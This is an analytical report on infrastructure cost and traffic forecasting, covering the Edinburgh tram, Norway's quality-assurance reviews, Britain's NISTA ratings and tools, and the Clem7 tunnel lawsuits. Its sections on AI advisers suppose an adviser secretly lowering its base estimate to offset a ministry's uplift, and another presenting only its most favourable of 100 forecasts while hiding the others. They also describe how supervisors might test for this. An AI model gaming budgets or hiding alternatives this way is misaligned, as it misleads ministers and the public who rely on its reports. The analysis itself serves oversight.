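The first recorded use of the 2004 uplifts was on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Transport Initiatives Edinburgh, a council-owned company, had estimated a base cost of £255 million for Line 2 and added £64 million for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. In October 2004 the engineers Ove Arup checked these figures for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. According to Flyvbjerg, they applied the rail uplifts of 40 and 57 per cent to the base cost, which gave a P50 budget of £357 million and a P80 budget of £400 million. They warned that even these budgets were probably too low, because the uplifts assumed a project ready for approval and Line 2 had not yet reached its outline business case.

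Nobody can compare that forecast with an outcome, because the council later approved a different line, from the airport to Newhaven. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 21*, from the public inquiry under Lord Hardie, describes what happened to the uplift in the meantime. In its draft business case of 2005, TIE set aside the 2004 guidance and used an older Treasury review. It classed the tram as "standard civil engineering", with an uplift of 44 per cent. Flyvbjerg, who gave expert evidence, said that all the projects in that category were roads and that the tram belonged in the non-standard category, at 66 per cent. The 2004 rail uplift would have been 57 per cent. The available funding could cover the 44 per cent uplift but not the other two. TIE's risk manager told the inquiry that the higher allowance "would just compromise the deliverability of the system".

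By the final business case of December 2007, TIE had dropped the uplift. It estimated the cost at £498 million, including a risk allowance of just under £49 million, and the council approved a budget of £545 million. TIE had calculated the allowance by Monte Carlo simulation at the 90 per cent level, and argued that this was stricter than the usual 80 per cent with an uplift on top. The inquiry rejected the argument. TIE's staff had listed the risks themselves and guessed the likelihood and cost of each, so their optimism carried through to the result even at the 90 per cent level. For moving underground pipes and cables, for example, they allowed about £11.5 million for risk on a price of £51.5 million, and the work ran over by about £50 million.

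The 2007 estimate was about £449 million without the risk allowance. The 2004 rail uplifts would have raised it to a budget of £629 million at P50 and £705 million at P80. These figures are rough, because the uplifts apply to constant prices and the business case may have included some inflation, but even the P50 budget is £84 million more than the money available.

| Date | Line | Figure | Amount |
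|---|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | Line 2 | Base estimate | £255m |
| October 2004 | Line 2 | TIE's estimate with allowances | about £320m |
| October 2004 | Line 2 | P50 and P80 forecasts | £357m and £400m |
| December 2007 | Airport to Newhaven | Estimate with risk allowance | £498m |
| December 2007 | Airport to Newhaven | Approved budget | £545m |
| Opened May 2014 | Airport to York Place | Inquiry's best estimate of final cost | £835.7m |
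| Projected in 2019 | Airport to Newhaven | Total with the later extension | over £1,043m |

The Edinburgh tram opened almost three years late and stopped at York Place, short of Newhaven. In March 2017 the council put the cost at £776.7 million. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 25* raises this to £835.7 million by adding items the council had left out, including compensation to businesses and the cost of borrowing. Some of these are not construction costs, so it is hard to calculate an exact overrun to compare with the rail class.

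Lord Hardie blames the failure mainly on how TIE managed the work. TIE had planned to finish the design and move the pipes and cables before construction began, but it signed the construction contract with neither complete. An uplift to the cost estimate would not have completed the design, but it would have shown the council in 2005 that the line might cost more than the city could pay, while there was still time to shorten the route or renegotiate. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry also criticised the official guidance, which let promoters reduce the uplift on their own judgement. By 2006 the department recommended a rail uplift of 66 per cent at a project's earliest stage, falling to 6 per cent at its latest. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that 6 per cent was too small and that he had never seen a reduction that proved justified.

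### What one overrun can show

The tram's overrun does not prove that the method was right, because anyone who had forecast a higher cost would have looked wise afterwards, whatever their reasoning. Nor does a final cost above £705 million show that the rail uplifts were too small, since one project in five should exceed its P80 budget even when that budget is correct.

A supervisor can learn a little from a single result. Of the two advisers whose P80 budgets hold 80 and 60 per cent of the time, the better one has a 20 per cent chance of an overrun and the worse one has a 40 per cent chance, so an overrun doubles the odds that the supervisor is dealing with the worse one. If the supervisor initially thought the two equally likely, there is still a one-in-three chance that the adviser is the better one. If the project had stayed within budget, the odds would favour the better adviser by only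 four to three.

Even this small shift is justified only if the supervisor picked the project before knowing how it ended. People study the Edinburgh tram because it went wrong, and a collection of famous failures would make any set of P80 budgets look bad. The council had not used a P80 budget for the tram. The size of the overrun is no better guide to whether P80 budgets are accurate, because a P80 budget does not specify how much the other 20 per cent of projects will cost.

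### Did British budgets improve?

In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) assessed reference class forecasting by comparing 39 British projects with 68 American ones. The British projects were transport schemes that were approved after 2003, finished before 2019 and cost more than $100 million. Their overruns averaged 5 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in an earlier study of British projects. They had P50 budgets, which about half of the projects should have stayed within, and 62 per cent did. The American planners had used Monte Carlo simulation to set P70 budgets, which 70 per cent of the projects should have stayed within, but only 53 per cent did. Park concludes that reference class forecasting has worked as promised, even where planners have political reasons to underestimate.

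The fall from 38 to 5 per cent is much less impressive than it looks. British departments discard their records after about six years, so Park had no earlier budgets and took the 38 per cent from a 2002 review by the consultancy Mott MacDonald for the Treasury. That review covered 50 large public projects, including buildings, whereas 35 of Park's 39 were roads. A fairer starting point is 20.4 per cent, the average cost overrun for roads in Flyvbjerg's 2002 study.

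The uplift could account for the rest of the fall, because Park measured overruns from budgets that already included contingency. A road with a base estimate of £100 million that ends up costing £120.4 million has an overrun of 20.4 per cent. After 2004, planners would have added the 15 per cent uplift for a P50 road budget and approved £115 million. At the same final cost, the overrun would then be 4.7 per cent, close to the 4.66 per cent average for Park's 35 British roads. The match is partly luck, since the older roads came from many countries and some of their estimates may also have included contingency. But the calculation shows that the measured overrun could have fallen this far without any road becoming cheaper.

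That is still a success for a forecaster, because the budgets came closer to the costs, but it is not a saving. Flyvbjerg acknowledged at the Edinburgh inquiry that a generous budget might even raise costs, because "if the money is there, it's going to be spent".

The 62 per cent is 24 projects out of 39, and perfectly calibrated P50 budgets would hold for at least that many about one time in ten. P50 budgets that hold too often are also miscalibrated, though Park treats the extra 12 points as overachievement. Planners could have brought the figure close to 100 per cent by doubling every budget. The average of 5 per cent is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −8 to 18 per cent, because results varied so widely. The median project finished 5 per cent under budget and the worst overran by 176 per cent.

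The American comparison is more informative because the American budgets were exceeded clearly more often than their stated confidence levels implied. These 68 budgets were built on simulation and, like Edinburgh's, were too low. The comparison does not establish how British planners would have done with simulation, since the two countries also differ in their contractors, funding and law. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the P70 level and compared only roads, the difference in average overruns was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

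For long-horizon advice, the study's most serious gap is that its sample leaves out cancelled and slow projects. Park included only completed projects, as the report acknowledges, and a railway approved in 2008 could enter the sample only if it opened within about eleven years. One that was late and over budget might still have been under construction when the study period ended. The sample has only four British projects that were not roads, so a ministry can learn almost nothing about railways from it.

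### The method inside an organisation

In January 2009 Denmark's parliament granted the state rail company 23.6 billion kroner to replace all the signals on its network, on a budget set by reference class forecasting. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) followed the programme over several years. In November 2015 the company admitted that the work was harder than expected, and its chief executive, finance chief and programme director soon resigned. Over the next two years the new managers announced that the programme would use up its whole reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than planned. The programme could still look successful in a dataset of costs alone, which would not show that a project had kept to its budget by delivering less.

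Themsen concludes that the method did not produce an accurate estimate. Drawing on actor–network theory, which treats knowledge as the product of a web of people and tools, he argues that no technique can remove bias from an estimate, because every estimate depends on "biased" efforts to establish it. One project cannot support so broad a claim, just as one tram could not settle the argument over uplifts. His account is more persuasive as a warning about where judgement re-enters the process, since people still price the works, choose the reference class, pick the percentile and decide what counts as finished.

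Research on reference class forecasting beyond these cases is mostly favourable. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers and found substantial evidence that the method improves cost estimates. In a Turkish study of 420 public buildings, researchers built the distribution from three-quarters of the projects and tested it on the rest. The method gave the best forecasts before design work, but linear regression and a type of neural network did better once designs were complete. In a study of 110 Icelandic transport projects, existing estimates were already accurate, so the researchers saw no urgent need for the method. Much of the supporting evidence comes from backtests, in which researchers apply the method to past projects. Park objects that because these projects had already been approved and completed, backtesting is a poor way to judge whether the method corrects optimism and misrepresentation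 about an uncertain future.

Accurate estimates may not lead to better choices, either. The review describes a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Uplifts would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that paid off, and the method did not improve the portfolio's economic performance overall. A uniform uplift raises every dam's estimate by the same proportion, so it rules out the marginal ones whether or not their estimates were too low.

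### Adding an uplift to an AI adviser's estimate

The 60 per cent that a ministry adds to a promoter's estimate for a railway is based on the past errors of human estimators, so it suits an AI adviser's estimate only if the adviser makes the same errors. An adviser that copies the promoter's figures probably does. But if the adviser has read the 2020 update, it may have allowed for overruns already, and adding the uplift would then count them twice, turning a £1.6 billion forecast into a budget of £2.56 billion.

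To work out an uplift for the adviser itself, the ministry would need the adviser's estimates for at least 20 or 30 completed railways. Each would have to be a base estimate without contingency, for a known planning stage and price level, produced without access to the final cost. The final costs of new railways will not be known for a decade, and those of old railways may be in the model's training data. The ministry would also have to repeat the exercise for each new model, whose errors could differ from the previous model's.

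Until it has such a record, the ministry would do better to add the uplift to the promoter's base estimate, because the reference class describes estimates of that kind. The adviser could still suggest a suitable class or argue that this line is safer than most. Under Kahneman and Tversky's rule, the ministry should adjust the forecast for that argument only as far as the adviser's record of picking out safe projects justifies, and not at all if the adviser has no such record.

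An adviser that expects an uplift can cancel it in advance by lowering its base estimate. Cantarelli and colleagues warn that human estimators may do this, choosing a base estimate that gives the figure they want once the uplift is added. If an honest base estimate for the railway is £1 billion, and the adviser wants the minister to see a budget of £1 billion, it can report £625 million, which the 60 per cent uplift raises to £1 billion. The ministry would believe it had a P80 budget, but the budget would have about a 30 per cent chance of holding, because seven in ten rail projects cost more than their honest base estimates.

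Updating the class would correct this very slowly, because each round would take as long as building a railway. If the line eventually cost £1.6 billion, it would enter the records with an overrun of 156 per cent and raise the next uplift, and estimators could respond by lowering their figures again.

Developers could accidentally train an AI adviser into this habit. If they reward it when clients accept its budgets, and the clients see only the uplifted figures, training will favour base estimates that look acceptable after the uplift. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend that one team make the estimates and an independent team apply the uplifts. This separation may not be enough with an AI adviser, because the department publishes its uplifts and they are probably in the model's training data.

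Supervisors can, however, test a model in a way that would not work with a human estimator, who would remember the first answer. They can ask for the same base estimate in two separate sessions, mentioning in one that the ministry will add 60 per cent and in the other that it will add nothing. The two estimates should match because they cover the same works. If the figure drops from £1 billion to £625 million when the model is told about the uplift, the model is offsetting it. Matching answers are less conclusive, since a model that always allows for an uplift would give the low figure twice. To catch that, the ministry would need an independent engineer to price the track, bridges and stations from the same drawings.

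## Review before approval: Norway's independent estimates and Britain's AI tools

Since 2000, Norway has paid outside consultants to check the cost estimates of its largest public projects before parliament votes on the money. The government introduced these reviews after a series of cost overruns in the 1990s. According to the Concept Research Programme's *Background and history*, the reviews at first covered only the final cost estimates of projects above 500 million kroner. In its 2005–2010 agreements with the consultants, the finance ministry added an earlier review of the choice of project. It also funds Concept, a group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology that collects data on the projects.

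### What the Norwegian reviewers check

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *R-108/25 The State project model* (2025) sets out the current rules. They cover state investments with a budget above 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for digital projects. They exclude oil investments, hospitals and the national grid company. They only partly cover railways, because Bane NOR, the state rail company, arranges its own check of the final estimate.

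The concept review, known as QA1, comes before the government chooses a broad solution to a problem. The responsible ministry must describe the problem, then use cost-benefit analysis to compare doing nothing with at least two conceptually different alternatives. The ministry must also give a P50 and a P85 cost for each. A northern and a coastal railway might not count as different enough, since both are railways. If the responsible ministry can show that no two real alternatives exist, the finance ministry may waive the review.

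The budget review, known as QA2, comes before the vote in parliament and has no such waiver. Consultants check the cost estimate, the contract strategy and the plan for managing the project. The finance ministry and the responsible ministry jointly hire the consultants from seven consortia that have a standing agreement with the finance ministry. *In search of success* (Welde, 2025) puts the average price at €0.27 million for a concept review and €0.23 million for a budget review, together less than 0.2 per cent of the project's cost. Concept reviews take an average of 290 days and budget reviews 195, though other preparation often continues in the meantime.

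### How a base cost becomes a budget

The project team starts with a base cost, the sum of the known items plus an allowance for details it knows it will need but has not yet specified. It then estimates how uncertain each quantity and price is, lists events that could change the cost, and gives each event a probability. The analysis must also include outside influences such as the construction market. The team combines all of these into a distribution of total costs and reads the P50 and P85 from it. The consultants propose their own P50 and P85 after checking this work.

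Suppose a road has ten parts, each with an expected cost of 1 billion kroner and a standard deviation of 0.2 billion. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √10 ≈ 0.63 billion. In a normal distribution the P85 is 1.036 standard deviations above the P50, so the P50 is 10 billion and the P85 is 10.66 billion. But wages and steel prices affect all ten parts. If their effect on the total has a standard deviation of 1 billion, the combined standard deviation is √(0.63² + 1²) ≈ 1.18 billion, and the P85 rises to 11.23 billion. A team that left out wage and steel price changes would report 10.66 billion as its P85, but that budget would have only a 71 per cent chance of being enough.

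Parliament normally approves a budget equal to the P85 minus the value of the reduction list, a ranking of cuts that managers can make if costs rise. If the cuts listed for the road are worth 0.3 billion, its total budget is 10.93 billion.

| Level | Example | Who controls the money up to this level |
|---|---|---|
| Base cost | 9.5bn kroner | The project team |
| Target budget (P50) | 10.0bn kroner | The project team, including its reserve |
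| Total budget (P85 minus the reduction list) | 10.9bn kroner | The agency or department above the project |

The team is expected to deliver the road for the target budget and needs permission from a higher level to spend the remaining 0.9 billion. When a project needs its own appropriation, the proposal must name who can give that permission. For most roads, railways and military projects, the extra money must come from funds that parliament has already allocated. This addresses Flyvbjerg's worry that people spend a generous budget because it is there.

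### How the Norwegian forecasts turned out

Klakegg (2025) reports in *State of Norwegian Projects* that 41 per cent of 94 projects cost less than their P50 target, and that final costs averaged 4.4 per cent above it. If the projects were independent, perfectly calibrated targets would produce a share this low about one time in twenty. With the correlation of 0.05 used earlier for projects that share a decade, the 94 projects would provide only as much information as 17 independent ones, and a share this low would not be unusual.

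About 74 per cent of projects finished within their total budgets, 11 points below the 85 per cent expected from P85 estimates. The reduction lists could explain some of that gap. In the road example, a budget of 10.93 billion has a 78 per cent chance of being enough if managers never make the cuts. Before deciding that the P85 estimates were too low, an auditor therefore needs to know whether managers made the cuts.

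*Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) found similar results in a larger sample of 111 projects. Three in four finished below budget, and the average final cost was 5 per cent under budget. But the projects finished ten months late on average, and only about a third met both their cost and schedule targets.

*Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) attributes results like these to better estimating methods combined with outside review. Low overruns alone are weak evidence for this explanation, because the estimates date from just before approval, when planners already know a great deal. Swedish projects, too, have on average finished close to the estimates made when the government approved them.

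Odeck and Welde provide better evidence by comparing Norwegian road projects from before and after the scheme began. Overruns fell, but the road authorities' estimates did not become more accurate. The authorities had begun to overestimate costs systematically. The outside consultants' estimates were more accurate.

Counting how many budgets hold would reward the authorities for this habit. Statisticians can discourage it with a score for percentile forecasts, sometimes called pinball loss. For a P85 forecast, the forecaster loses 0.85 points for each billion the final cost is over the forecast and 0.15 points for each billion it is under. The expected loss is lowest when the final cost has an 85 per cent chance of staying within the forecast.

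Suppose that 85 per cent of roads of a certain kind cost 10 billion kroner each and the other 15 per cent cost 13 billion. A forecaster who always says 11.2 billion estimates enough to cover the cost 85 per cent of the time, and loses an average of 0.85 × 0.18 + 0.15 × 1.53 ≈ 0.38 points. A forecaster who always says 14 billion estimates enough every time, but loses an average of 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.53 points.

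### Growth before the budget review

Norwegian estimates often rose a great deal before the consultants checked the final figure. Welde, Aass and Haaskjold (2025) collect earlier findings and add their own in *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, a study of early cost control.

| Projects | Period | Change in estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 early cases | First estimate to formal approval | +70% to +1,300% |
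| 27 | Concept review to budget review | +43% on average |
| 12 later ones | Concept review to budget review | −3% on average |
| 20 | Cost target to end of preliminary planning | +3% on average |

A project estimated at 10 billion kroner at its concept review would reach 14.3 billion by its budget review if its estimate grew by the average for the 27 projects. If it then ended 4.4 per cent above its P50, it would cost 14.9 billion, with most of the increase coming before approval. As in Sweden, the government would have chosen the project using the early figure, although the choice could still have been right if the estimates for the alternatives would have grown as much.

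Since 2017 the finance ministry has required projects to plan towards a cost target and log every change. The later figures suggest that this has helped, but several of the 12 later projects had also become smaller. The 3 per cent growth also excludes any change in cost between the choice of concept and the setting of the target. Rail has been less encouraging, and in 2021 Norway's national audit office found that estimates for Bane NOR's intercity lines had risen by nearly 43 per cent since the concept review.

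The averages cover only completed projects, and unfinished ones could also worsen the record. Welde lists cost increases so far of 84 per cent for a life science building, 41 per cent for a Viking museum and 19 per cent for an undersea road tunnel.

The scheme preserves forecasts for projects that never get built. By Welde's count, the government rejected or shelved 71 of the 128 projects that went through a concept review. Nobody will learn their final costs, but an auditor can use their estimates to gauge how much selection adds to measured overruns.

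### Britain's delivery ratings

Britain's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) follows major projects before and after approval. The government formed it in April 2025 by merging two older bodies. Every quarter, the senior official responsible for a project rates its chances of meeting its objectives on time and on budget as green, amber or red. If NISTA has supported or reviewed the project in the past six months, it publishes its own rating instead.

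Of the 189 projects in NISTA's annual report for 2025–26 (2026), 29 were rated green, 109 amber and 34 red at the end of March 2026, and the other 17 were exempt. Among the 68 infrastructure and construction projects, 39 were amber and 10 red, according to BCIS's *Most major infrastructure and construction projects require intervention to stay on track* (2026).

These ratings are hard to score. Officially, red means that success appears unachievable, but NISTA stresses that a red project will not necessarily fail. The rating describes a project's chances if its current problems continue, and is meant to make someone fix them. If a red project then succeeds, the rating may have been wrong, or it may have prompted the help that saved the project.

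An auditor could still check whether green projects finish within budget more often than red ones, but NISTA's annual report does not give the figures needed. Of the 42 projects that left the portfolio during the year, 26 reported that they had delivered their objectives and seven closed early. NISTA also reports that 17 left with a green rating, 21 with amber and three with red, but not which of these delivered their objectives. Projects that leave the portfolio have rarely finished. In April 2026 NISTA cut the portfolio to 81 projects and returned the rest to their departments, which will make many of them harder to follow.

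### The Early Warning System and Scout

NISTA's Early Warning System applies machine learning to data departments already submit about their projects, and flags projects at risk of moving to a red rating. NISTA is building these flags into its reviews, but officials still decide how to respond to them. The flags are most useful for projects that NISTA staff are not actively watching.

The tool predicts a project's rating rather than its final cost or opening date, so it may reproduce the habits of the people who give the ratings. If officials are slow to admit trouble, a tool that predicts their ratings perfectly will also be slow to warn of it. Its accuracy could also be misleading. If 14 of the 138 green and amber projects turned red within a year, a tool that never gave a warning would still be correct for about 90 per cent of them.

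Acting on the flags makes them harder to test. If a flag prompts a review and the review solves the problem, a correct warning will look like a false alarm. Or NISTA's reviewers may rate the project more harshly than its own official did, and the warning will look correct because someone checked. NISTA could separate these effects by running the tool on every project and withholding some flags from reviewers for a trial period, though it might then miss a chance to help the projects whose flags it withheld.

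Scout, NISTA's other tool, reads documents for the teams that carry out its reviews. A team may receive up to 150 documents, including plans and business cases. NISTA's *Supporting assurance reviews for government's infrastructure projects* explains that Scout analyses them using the authority's review handbooks, then lists its findings in order of priority, with links to the relevant pages. The human reviewers decide which findings to pursue, question the project's managers and write the report. The Government Analysis Function's *Case study* reports trials of Scout in reviews of 11 major projects.

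According to a government blog post about NISTA's tools, Scout halves preparation time and is "over 90% accurate in mimicking human judgement" when choosing lines of enquiry. That is useful to a busy team, but the accuracy figure measures agreement with reviewers, who may miss the problem that later makes a project fail. In Edinburgh, a tool that agreed with the tram company's staff about the risk of moving pipes would have shared their mistake.

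Neither NISTA's annual report nor these descriptions of its tools include a test of whether ratings, warnings or findings predicted final results. The tools are new, so few of the projects they have examined can have finished. But the annual report is the fourteenth in its series, so someone could already test the older ratings against final costs and dates.

Norway's reviews are better suited to auditing a forecaster, because each produces a number that an outsider can compare with the final cost. SKUP's *Kvalitetssikret etter alle statens regler* describes how Norwegian journalists listed every project that went through a budget review between 2000 and 2008 and compared its final or latest projected cost with the consultants' P50 and P85 estimates. Britain's ratings change as a project does, so they are more useful for managing it during construction. NISTA could get both benefits by asking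 each official for the probability that the project will stay within a stated budget and keeping every answer.

### What to record on the day of the advice

Norwegian projects must send Concept their appraisal, both review reports, risk analysis, final management plan and closure report. A ministry that consults an AI adviser needs a similar file, with some additions because the adviser is a model.

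| Record | Example for the northern line | Use once the results are known |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, settings, instructions and search tools | Identifies which adviser gave the forecast |
| Inputs | The question, the promoter's business case and every page the model looked up | Separates poor reasoning from missing information |
| Probabilities | P50 and P80 costs, opening dates and passenger numbers | Provides forecasts to score |
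| Alternatives | The same forecasts for the coastal line and for building nothing | Helps to measure the effect of selection |
| Assumptions | Route, number of stations, price level and start date | Separates forecasting errors from later changes |

The ministry has to save the answers themselves, because it may be unable to run the model again once the developer retires it. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so if staff ask ten times and keep only the answer they like, the file will misrepresent the model's advice. They should keep all ten and mark the one the minister saw.

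The forecasts also need definitions that someone can apply ten years later. "Final cost" may or may not include land, trains, interest and compensation, which is why Edinburgh's tram has two official totals that differ by £59 million. The file should state what counts, who will publish the figure and what the line must include, so that a project cannot appear to keep to its budget by delivering less.

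Plans will change after the advice, so the ministry also needs a log of changes. Suppose the northern line had a P80 budget of £2 billion and cost £2.3 billion, but the minister added two stations. If an engineer priced the stations at £400 million when the minister added them, the original line cost about £1.9 billion, which is within the budget. Without that price, the auditor could only guess whether the original line had exceeded its budget. Welde and colleagues found that Norwegian logs often omit who decided on a change, what it cost or when it happened, even though the ministry requires them.

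Finally, someone other than the promoter or the model's developer should keep a dated copy, as Concept does in Norway, until the line has opened and its final cost is known.

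## Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel and the suit against its traffic forecaster

Norway's reviewers check a forecast before parliament votes on funding. Investors in Clem7, a toll tunnel in Brisbane, sued its traffic forecaster after losing their money, and received their last payments ten years after investing.

### The bid and the prospectus

In 2004 three construction groups and a bank formed a consortium to bid for the tunnel, which Brisbane City Council wanted a private company to finance, build and operate. The consortium hired the engineering firm AECOM in April 2005 to forecast the traffic, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Rivercity Motorway Finance Pty Ltd v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd* (2012). Investors later alleged that up to A$1 million of AECOM's A$2.5 million fee depended on the consortium winning. According to the same court's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2015),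 they also alleged that AECOM's earlier forecasts for the council, made with a different model, were about 50 per cent lower.

AECOM's final report in May 2006 gave two forecasts, a lower "bank" case for lenders and a higher "base" case for shareholders. The consortium's RiverCity Motorway companies raised about A$700 million from shareholders that year and borrowed another A$1.4 billion. Their prospectus included only the base case.

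Some of AECOM's staff had doubts about the forecast. The Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 7)* (2016) describes an email from November 2005 in which one employee asked colleagues to tell the consortium that AECOM considered the low case "the most realistic scenario". In July 2006, about two weeks after the date of the prospectus, another employee wrote that the forecasts rested on perhaps 20 key assumptions, each with a plausible range. He had seen each one "pushed to the most favourable position for the revenue", and thought it was possible but unlikely that all of them would prove correct. AECOM denied that it had thought the base case unlikely or the low case more realistic. The judge said only that the July email might be open to more than one interpretation.

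Small favourable choices can compound into a large error. If each of 20 assumptions raises the traffic forecast by 5 per cent, together they multiply it by 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65. A reviewer who checked the assumptions one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

### Forecast and actual traffic

The prospectus forecast about 100,000 vehicles a day 18 months after opening, according to The Construction Index's *Aecom sued* (2012). The tunnel opened in March 2010, and traffic averaged 24,000 vehicles a day in the first six months of tolls. Traffic was still around that level two years later, although RiverCity had at times cut the toll by as much as half. In 2016 it was 27,000 vehicles a day, according to the owner's data reported by Road Pricing (2016), a blog about tolls.

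RiverCity collapsed in February 2011 owing A$1.3 billion, less than a year after the tunnel opened. Queensland Motorways bought the tunnel in 2013 for A$618 million, about a fifth of what it had cost to build.

### The claims against AECOM

Three groups sued AECOM in May 2012.

| Who sued | Amount claimed | How the suit ended |
|---|---|---|
| RiverCity's receivers | A$1.68bn | Settled in July 2015 |
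| WestLB, a lender | A$76m | Settled with the receivers' suit |
| 696 investors | A$150m to A$250m | Settled in 2016 for A$121m |

The receivers had to show more than that the forecast was wrong. Their main allegation was that AECOM had no reasonable grounds for its figures. They said it had modelled only the weekday peak and multiplied the result by "expansion factors" to get daily and yearly traffic. They said these factors came from untolled roads, which carry more of their traffic outside the peak than toll roads do. If 6,000 vehicles use a tunnel in the peak hour, a factor of 14 gives 84,000 a day, while a factor of 10 gives 60,000. The receivers also alleged that AECOM had never compared its forecasts with actual traffic on similar toll roads, which would have been a simple way to take the outside view.

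AECOM denied the allegations, citing the consortium's instructions, the disclaimers in its reports and eleven later events that it blamed for the low traffic. It also brought claims against ten other parties to make them share any damages. These parties included the consortium's members, the lawyers who had worked on the prospectus and an institute that, according to AECOM, had supplied the population and employment forecasts.

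The terms of the 2015 settlement are confidential, but New Matilda's *Tunnels And Toll-Roads* (2016) put the payment at A$280 million. AECOM settled with the investors shortly before a trial due to start in September 2016. The Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016) approved the payment of A$121 million. Of this, A$19.2 million went on the investors' legal costs and a further share went to the company that had funded the suit. AECOM admitted nothing, and no court decided whether it had reasonable grounds for its forecasts, so the cause of the error has not been well established, although its size has.

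### Toll-road forecasts elsewhere

Toll road traffic forecasts are commonly too high, and Clem7's was an extreme case. *Error and optimism bias in toll road traffic forecasts* (Robert Bain, 2009) compared forecast and actual traffic on just over 100 privately financed toll roads in several countries. Actual traffic averaged 23 per cent below forecast, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. Clem7's traffic was about 76 per cent below forecast, roughly two standard deviations worse than the average. A different forecaster, the engineering firm Arup, did little better on Brisbane's next toll tunnel, Airport Link. That tunnel carried 47,000 vehicles a day in December 2012 against a forecast of 135,000, according to Road Pricing's *Brisconnections goes into receivership* (2013), though holidays reduce traffic in that month.

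Charging a toll does not by itself make forecasts too high. Welde and Odeck (2011), in *Do Planners Get It Right?*, found that forecasts for 25 Norwegian toll roads were within a few per cent of actual traffic on average. Norway's toll roads differ from those Bain studied in many ways, one of which is that private investors do not compete for them with rival traffic forecasts.

### Why the winning forecast is too high

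A bidder who expects more traffic expects more revenue, so it can offer the government better terms. The bidder with the highest forecast therefore tends to win. This is the winner's curse, as in the bypass example.

Suppose ten bidders forecast the traffic in the same tunnel. All ten forecasts are unbiased, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The highest forecast will be too high unless all ten are too low, which happens one time in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰).

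To find how far too high it is on average, let Φ(z) be the chance that a single error is below z standard deviations. The largest error is below z only if all ten are, so the chance of that is Φ(z)¹⁰. This reaches one half at z ≈ 1.50, which is the median error of the highest forecast. The mean is slightly larger, because the biggest errors pull it up. Differentiating Φ(z)¹⁰ gives the probability density of the largest error, and its mean is

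∫ z × 10 φ(z) Φ(z)⁹ dz ≈ 1.54,

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all values of z. The highest of the ten forecasts is therefore 1.54 × 20 ≈ 31 per cent too high on average.

| Number of forecasts | Average error of the highest, in standard deviations | Average error if one standard deviation is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 17% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 31% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 50% |
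| 1,000 | 3.24 | 65% |

When a forecast is 31 per cent too high, actual traffic is 24 per cent below it, which is almost exactly the average shortfall Bain found. The match depends on the numbers in the example, and with three bidders it would require a standard deviation of about 35 per cent. Still, honest forecasters could have produced much of that shortfall.

Selecting the highest forecast is unlikely, on its own, to have produced Clem7's error. AECOM's forecast was about four times the actual traffic, or 300 per cent too high, while the highest of 1,000 forecasts in the example is only 65 per cent too high on average. Selection may have contributed, but measuring its share would require the losing bidders' forecasts.

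An AI adviser can recreate the problem without any rival bidders. Suppose it drafts 100 plans for a railway, forecasts the benefits of each and shows the minister only the one with the highest forecast, perhaps without mentioning the other 99. If the plans are equally good and the errors are like those of the bidders, the forecast the minister sees is 50 per cent too high on average.

Real differences between the plans reduce the error but do not remove it. Suppose ten plans have true benefits that vary with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the average plan's benefit, and forecasting errors are equally large. The best-looking plan will have a forecast about 44 per cent above the average plan's benefit, but a true benefit only about 22 per cent above it. It is still the right plan to choose, but the ministry should expect only half of the forecast advantage. In general, the fraction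 of the forecast advantage to expect is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true benefits and σ is that of the errors.

The ministry could also ask a different forecaster to assess the chosen plan without seeing the first forecast. Because the ministry didn't use the second forecast to choose the plan, that forecaster's errors should average out to zero if they are independent of the first adviser's. Asking the same model again is much less useful, because it may repeat whatever mistake made the plan look good. Either way, the ministry should record how many plans the adviser considered.

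### Liability as a form of supervision

If the press figure for the 2015 settlement is right, the settlements over AECOM's forecasts came to about A$401 million, some 160 times the alleged fee. A firm that expected to pay that much on even one forecast in a hundred would lose more than it earned, so the threat of a suit ought to make forecasters careful.

The threat of a lawsuit is weaker when someone else pays. AECOM's chief counsel said that the 2015 settlement had not hurt the Australian subsidiary's finances, and the judge suggested that its parent company or an insurer might have paid it. The subsidiary had net assets of about A$166 million, a tenth of what the receivers alone were claiming. RiverCity's companies, which the investors also sued, were already in liquidation.

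The penalty also came late. AECOM finished the forecasts in May 2006, and the investors received their final payments in November 2016, according to their law firm, Maurice Blackburn. A forecaster could repeat the same mistake for years before learning that it was expensive. If the adviser were an AI, a settlement that late could influence only what its developer did next.

A developer might write better disclaimers. The Clem7 prospectus warned investors that they bore the risk of errors in the expansion factors, and the law firm named in it "expressly disclaims and takes no responsibility for any part of this PDS", as the Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 3)* (2014) records. An adviser can add such wording without improving the forecast. But if the prospectus had included the bank case and explained how AECOM was paid, investors could have judged the base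 case better, and AECOM would have been harder to sue.

Legal liability depends on whether the forecaster had reasonable grounds, which is a good standard for long-horizon advice because honest forecasters are sometimes unlucky. But investors sue only when they lose money, so they don't sue over a reckless forecast that happens to come true or an overcautious one that stops a good tunnel from being built. Forecasters who fear a suit therefore have a reason to aim low, which would replace an upward bias with a downward one.

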